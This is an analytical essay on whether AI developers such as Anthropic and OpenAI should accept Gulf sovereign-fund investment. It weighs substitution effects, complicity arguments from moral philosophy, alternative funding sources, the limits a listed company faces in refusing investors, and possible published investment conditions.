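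OpenAI's difficulties raising money this autumn suggest, however, that MGX would not automatically give OpenAI the money that Anthropic refused. OpenAI was already asking UAE funds for as much as $10 billion, and its round was still open in December. MGX could have bought more OpenAI shares at any point if it had wanted them at that price. If Anthropic had refused its investment, MGX would have had more cash but no new reason to accept OpenAI's valuation.

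MGX raised its $49 billion fund for AI deals, so any money an AI lab refused would probably stay in the industry, though it could go to data centres or chip makers. Qatar's and Kuwait's funds can buy property or government bonds instead. If a fund bought SpaceX shares on the stock exchange, the money would go to the seller and xAI would get none of it.

Investors can replace one another too. In 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for the Anthropic shares that FTX held, and a company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala became the largest buyer. Refusing money from only one country may do little more than change which Gulf state owns the shares.

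Refusal can also reduce what a government earns, even if the government invests just as much. Each $1 billion that MGX put into Anthropic in February 2026 was worth about $4 billion after the first day of trading. The same sum put into OpenAI's March round would be worth about $1.5 billion at the valuation OpenAI sought in November. If Anthropic had refused and the money had gone to OpenAI instead, Abu Dhabi would have been about $2.5 billion poorer for every billion it moved. Nobody knew this in February, and OpenAI might have turned out to be the better investment.

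### Does refusal influence anyone else?

The closest precedent comes from Hollywood. In 2019 the talent and events company Endeavor returned $400 million to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi. Few American companies did the same. The next year, the Saudi fund bought about $500 million of shares in Live Nation, another entertainment company. When the investment firm Silver Lake took Endeavor private in 2025, the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala was among the investors.

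Google employees who opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, changed Google's policies but did not stop the programme. Thousands of them signed a protest letter in 2018, and Google let the contract lapse. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and abusive surveillance, and kept those pledges until 2025. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, and later expanded it.

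Staff could matter more at an AI developer, where a few researchers are very hard to replace. OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. No comparable protest is known to have followed the publication of Amodei's memo about Gulf investors, so Anthropic has had little evidence that accepting the money would drive researchers away.

A company that refuses the money can also lobby for a ban without facing the charge of hypocrisy that followed Amodei's memo. But lawmakers have other reasons to favour or oppose these deals, so one company's example would probably not decide the matter.

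### Is a company responsible if a rival would have accepted?

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, badly needs work, and a colleague can get him a job developing them. If George declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job and do it faster. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked people's special responsibility for what they do themselves.

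Anthropic's case for accepting the money resembles the utilitarian advice to George. The company believes that AI development will go better if a cautious developer stays at the frontier, and that turning down capital would help less cautious rivals. William MacAskill defends this type of reasoning for individuals in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), arguing that a morally controversial job can be justified if someone else would otherwise do it and the person uses the salary to do good. The reasoning depends on accurate predictions, though, and people tend to overestimate the benefits of their own success.

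In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, if OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other two, nobody would be responsible for the industry's dependence on unelected rulers. The comparison is imperfect, because each gunman fires whatever the other does, while a rival developer may take the extra money only if the first company refuses it.

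In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz makes responsibility depend on what people knowingly join. He holds that an airman who took part in the firebombing of Dresden shares responsibility for it, even though one aircraft more or less made no difference. A company that sells shares to MGX joins a plan to make money from AI, and repression is not part of that plan. A company that adapted a chatbot to help officials find illegal criticism would be much closer to the airman. By Kutz's test, developers therefore have more reason to worry about their government contracts than about their shareholders.

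In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a contribution matters to it, and how far the contributor knows about and shares the wrongdoer's purpose. On this view, being replaceable reduces a company's blame without removing it. This seems the most useful approach for investment. A fund's profits on AI shares add to a fortune that could already pay for the UAE's police and prisons many times over, so the contribution to repression is small but not zero. Amodei knew about it when he wrote that the deals would probably enrich "dictators".

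### Where else could the money come from?

| Source | Recent amounts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17bn at Anthropic and $10bn at OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 | Customers can leave, while compute bills are mostly fixed |
| Public share sales | About $91.6bn received by Anthropic, before fees; about $75bn raised by SpaceX | The share price can fall before the next sale |
| Cloud and chip companies | $26bn of Anthropic shares bought privately in November; up to $27.5bn still available | They are also its suppliers, and some compete with it |
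| Pension funds and endowments | University of California's endowment in talks with OpenAI | Most make small, cautious investments in private companies |
| Norway's oil fund | About $2tn in total assets | Cannot buy shares in unlisted companies |
| EU gigafactory plan | €30bn planned, about €1bn of public money committed | Most of the money still has to be found |

Revenue is the best substitute because it doesn't bring in a new owner. Anthropic's compute costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent of revenue a year later, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company has since returned to an operating loss, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute. OpenAI's position is weaker, as its annualised revenue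 was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes.

The stock market can provide far more money than the Gulf funds have, but share prices change quickly. Anthropic's shares traded at roughly $82 in late November, just below the offer price, and above $110 on 1 December. To raise another $10 billion, the company would have to sell about 122 million shares at $82, or about 91 million at $110.

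Cloud and chip companies have already promised Anthropic more money. Google has up to $10 billion of financing left to provide, AMD up to $2.5 billion and Amazon up to $15 billion. Anthropic has to meet conditions to get it, such as revenue targets for Google's money and computing milestones for Amazon's. The $26 billion private sale in November included an advance on earlier promises, which Zinner calculates reduced later financing from Google and AMD by $12.5 billion. The cloud and chip companies already have more leverage over Anthropic than any Gulf fund does, so replacing MGX's money with Google's would reduce Anthropic's dependence on an authoritarian government but increase its dependence on a competitor.

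Pension funds in rich countries hold more than $50 trillion, 0.1% of which would be more than $50 billion. Some of these funds already invest in AI through MGX and could in principle buy the same shares directly. But a small fund may lack the staff to judge an AI developer or the contacts to get into its funding round, which is partly why it pays MGX.

Norway's fund could not join the private funding rounds, but it can buy Anthropic's shares now that they trade on Nasdaq. The fund owns on average about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies. A stake of that size in Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion at the offer price. Buying from other shareholders would give Anthropic no cash, though it would support the price at which the company could sell more shares.

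Singapore's GIC and Temasek are much more active, and both invested in Anthropic's May 2026 round. But a rule against authoritarian money might exclude them too. V-Dem has classed Singapore as an electoral autocracy, and Freedom House rates it "Partly Free". A developer that refused money from MGX but accepted it from GIC would have to explain why it treated them differently. It could cite Singapore's regular elections and much higher scores than the UAE's, or adopt a rule that covers only closed autocracies.

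Public programmes are currently far too small. Stanciuc reports that the EU invited bids in July 2026 for seven AI gigafactories, or very large computing centres, and had committed about €1 billion of public money by October. At the American construction cost used earlier, that would pay for roughly 25 megawatts, an eighth of the capacity that G42's builders have finished in Abu Dhabi.

### Did Anthropic need Gulf money?

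Anthropic needed investors in 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its revenue in the first half of that year at $1.16 billion. Compute alone cost roughly $2.3 billion. Amodei could not have known that revenue would be 14 times higher a year later.

By the middle of 2026, however, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. (Tully gives $122 billion, probably because he counts only cash and short-term investments.) By Mowshowitz's figures, the company had spent about $10 billion more than it earned in the five and a half years since its founding. Investors from outside the Gulf had provided many times that amount.

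If all the Gulf funds together had supplied $15 billion by then, more than twice the most that MGX can have paid in February, Anthropic would still have had $116 billion without that money or any replacement for it. The lenders who finance its data centres would have treated it much the same. Amodei's fear in July 2025 that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without Middle Eastern capital was reasonable, but it does not fit what happened afterwards. Gulf demand may also have raised the share price or encouraged other investors, which outsiders cannot check.

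Anthropic continued to accept the money as its need for it declined. Qatar's fund invested again in the May round, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, though some lists of investors omitted it. In November, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering (Pereira, 2026, *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer*). Investors often order more than they want when they expect to get only part of it, so the true demand was lower. Even so, Anthropic could have sold MGX's shares to someone else.

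The company's future commitments are the best remaining argument for more investors. The table is based on the pessimistic assumption that revenue does not grow between October 2026 and the end of 2030.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reserves in mid-2026 ($131bn), plus what Anthropic kept from the listing and the private sale ($117bn) | $248bn |
| 17 quarters of revenue at $17.0bn | $289bn |
| Costs other than compute, at the rate of early 2026 | −$68bn |
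| Obligations due by the end of 2030 | −$452bn |
| Left over | $17bn |

So Anthropic could just about pay for all its commitments until 2030 with no growth and no new investors. If revenue were 10 per cent lower, it would be about $12 billion short, but it could then cut some commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that depend on a supplier's own financing, buildings or approvals. The largest known example is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

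Anthropic therefore does not need Gulf money now to meet its existing obligations. It might want the money to buy more compute than it has already ordered, as Mowshowitz expects it will. It would need outside capital most urgently after a fall in AI share prices, when stock market investors had retreated and a sovereign fund might be one of the few buyers left. If Anthropic wants to be able to refuse Gulf money at that point, it should decide on its terms while it still has other choices.

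### Can a listed company refuse an investor?

Before its listing, Anthropic could decide who owned its shares. In May 2026, according to Caproasia, it warned that any sale or transfer without board approval was void, including sales through investment vehicles. It named eight trading platforms that lacked this approval. A private company with this rule can exclude a sovereign fund completely, as long as it also checks who invests through each vehicle.

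The share offering was Anthropic's last good opportunity to choose its investors. In an offering, the company and its banks decide how many shares each large investor gets. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic did not guarantee investors any of the shares they requested, so it could have asked its banks to leave MGX out. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies at the time, so a refusal might have caused some diplomatic embarrassment.

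Since 19 November, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic's ordinary shares from another shareholder, so Anthropic cannot stop MGX from buying another $5 billion of them. The company can still decline to sell new shares privately to a Gulf fund, and it could try to limit what a foreign state does with the shares it buys. US law, for example, caps foreigners at 25 per cent of an airline's votes, and airlines' charters typically suspend votes above that limit. A similar rule would change little at Anthropic, because the founders already control the general vote.

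Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, refusing a fund's money is less effective, because the fund can buy shares there anyway. Refusal also matters less, because the company gets none of the money from those purchases and so the fund gains no leverage over it. A fund with a large holding could threaten to lower the price by selling, though it would lose money by doing so. Ownership may also become more visible. Large investment managers covered by US reporting rules must disclose their American shares every quarter, and Mubadala and the Public Investment Fund already do so.

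### What could published conditions contain?

A company that accepts Gulf money could limit the risks by announcing its terms before it negotiates. The rules below are examples, and the last column compares them with deals described earlier.

| Condition | Possible rule | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on ownership | At most 3% for any one state, counting all its funds together | MGX owns at least 1.1% of Anthropic |
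| Limit on each round | At most 10% of new money from any one state | UAE funds discussed up to $10bn of OpenAI's round, or half of its reduced target |
| No control | No board seat, observer or unpublished technical information | No Gulf fund is known to have a board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Disclosure | Publish the amount, price, buying vehicle and ultimate owner within 30 days | Humain published its $3bn investment in xAI; most others are secret |
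| No link to other business | Separate negotiators, and a signed statement by the board that no contract or site depended on the investment | OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi days before the first money arrived |

A limit on an investor's share of each funding round matters more than a limit on its ownership, because a company depends on the money it is about to receive. MGX could own 1 per cent of a developer and still supply half of its next round. The ownership limit should cover related funds, or a government could divide its stake among MGX, Mubadala and a lesser-known vehicle.

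Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers show how a cap can fail. They cap Amazon at 12 per cent of the company and Google at 14.99 per cent, but each investor can waive its own cap. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent, so it has presumably waived the cap or agreed a new one. A sovereign fund should not be able to waive its own cap, and the company should have to announce any exception.

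Separating investment from other business is the hardest condition to enforce. A strict ban on doing both with the same country would force OpenAI to choose between MGX's money and its Abu Dhabi data centre. Using separate negotiators for each deal is more practical, but Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and the data-centre group, so only OpenAI's side would really be separate. OpenAI could also publish any investor request that goes beyond financial matters, which would make most governments more careful about what they asked.

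Publishing the terms makes them harder to abandon. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can strengthen their position by giving themselves more to lose if they give way. In the earlier example, OpenAI would agree to any request that cost it less than about $550 million, because refusing might drive an investor away. If breaking a published promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust and lawsuits, it would refuse every such request, and the investor would have little reason to make one. An unpublished resolution to "hold firm", like the one in Amodei's memo, is weaker because outsiders cannot tell when the company breaks it.

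Abu Dhabi has accepted similar principles before. In 2008 it agreed with Singapore and the US Treasury that sovereign funds should invest for commercial reasons and not to advance their governments' geopolitical goals. The agreement was voluntary and unenforceable, but a developer could write the same promise into a contract.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost to the developer | Likely effect | Enforceability |
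|---|---|---|---|
| One company refuses | Small for Anthropic now; large for OpenAI | Ends leverage over that company from future investment; moves little money overall | Good for new shares, impossible for traded ones |
| Industry agreement | Shared among those who join | Reduces the pressure to accept, if all the main developers join | Weak, since each gains by leaving; possible antitrust trouble |
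| Legal ban | Shared by all companies it covers | The largest reduction in Gulf ownership | Strong for direct purchases, weaker for pooled funds |
| Acceptance on published conditions | Some money lost if investors reject the terms | Limits leverage but not the government's profits | Outsiders can check stakes but not private conversations |
| Acceptance without limits | None at first | The most capital, with leverage that can grow unseen | Nothing to enforce |

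A legal ban would do the most to end the race to the bottom that Amodei described, and Britain has shown that a democracy can pass one quickly. In 2023 a group funded mainly by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who chairs Mubadala, tried to buy the *Daily Telegraph*. The following year Parliament barred foreign states from controlling British newspapers. In 2025 the government decided to let state-backed investors hold passive stakes of up to 15 per cent in them. That cap would not affect any known Gulf holding in OpenAI or Anthropic.

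An American ban is unlikely soon, because the US government has asked the UAE to invest more. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a ban covers indirect investment, for example if MGX supplied a tenth of a BlackRock fund that bought OpenAI shares. A ban on buying shares would not cover data-centre deals, which carry greater security risks. Gulf funds could also respond by investing more in developers outside the United States, such as Mistral.

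Companies could reach an industry agreement without waiting for a law, but OpenAI has shown no clear interest in joining one, and its rivals could not force it to.

Anthropic can now either refuse new Gulf money or accept it on published conditions. It would lose little by refusing, and doing so would mainly keep Gulf investors from gaining leverage over it before the next downturn. Conditions would achieve much of that while keeping Gulf capital available. OpenAI could lose the largest investor in an unfinished round by refusing, so conditions are the more realistic demand. They would still be useful, because OpenAI has an investment, a data centre and government contracts that all involve the same ruling family.
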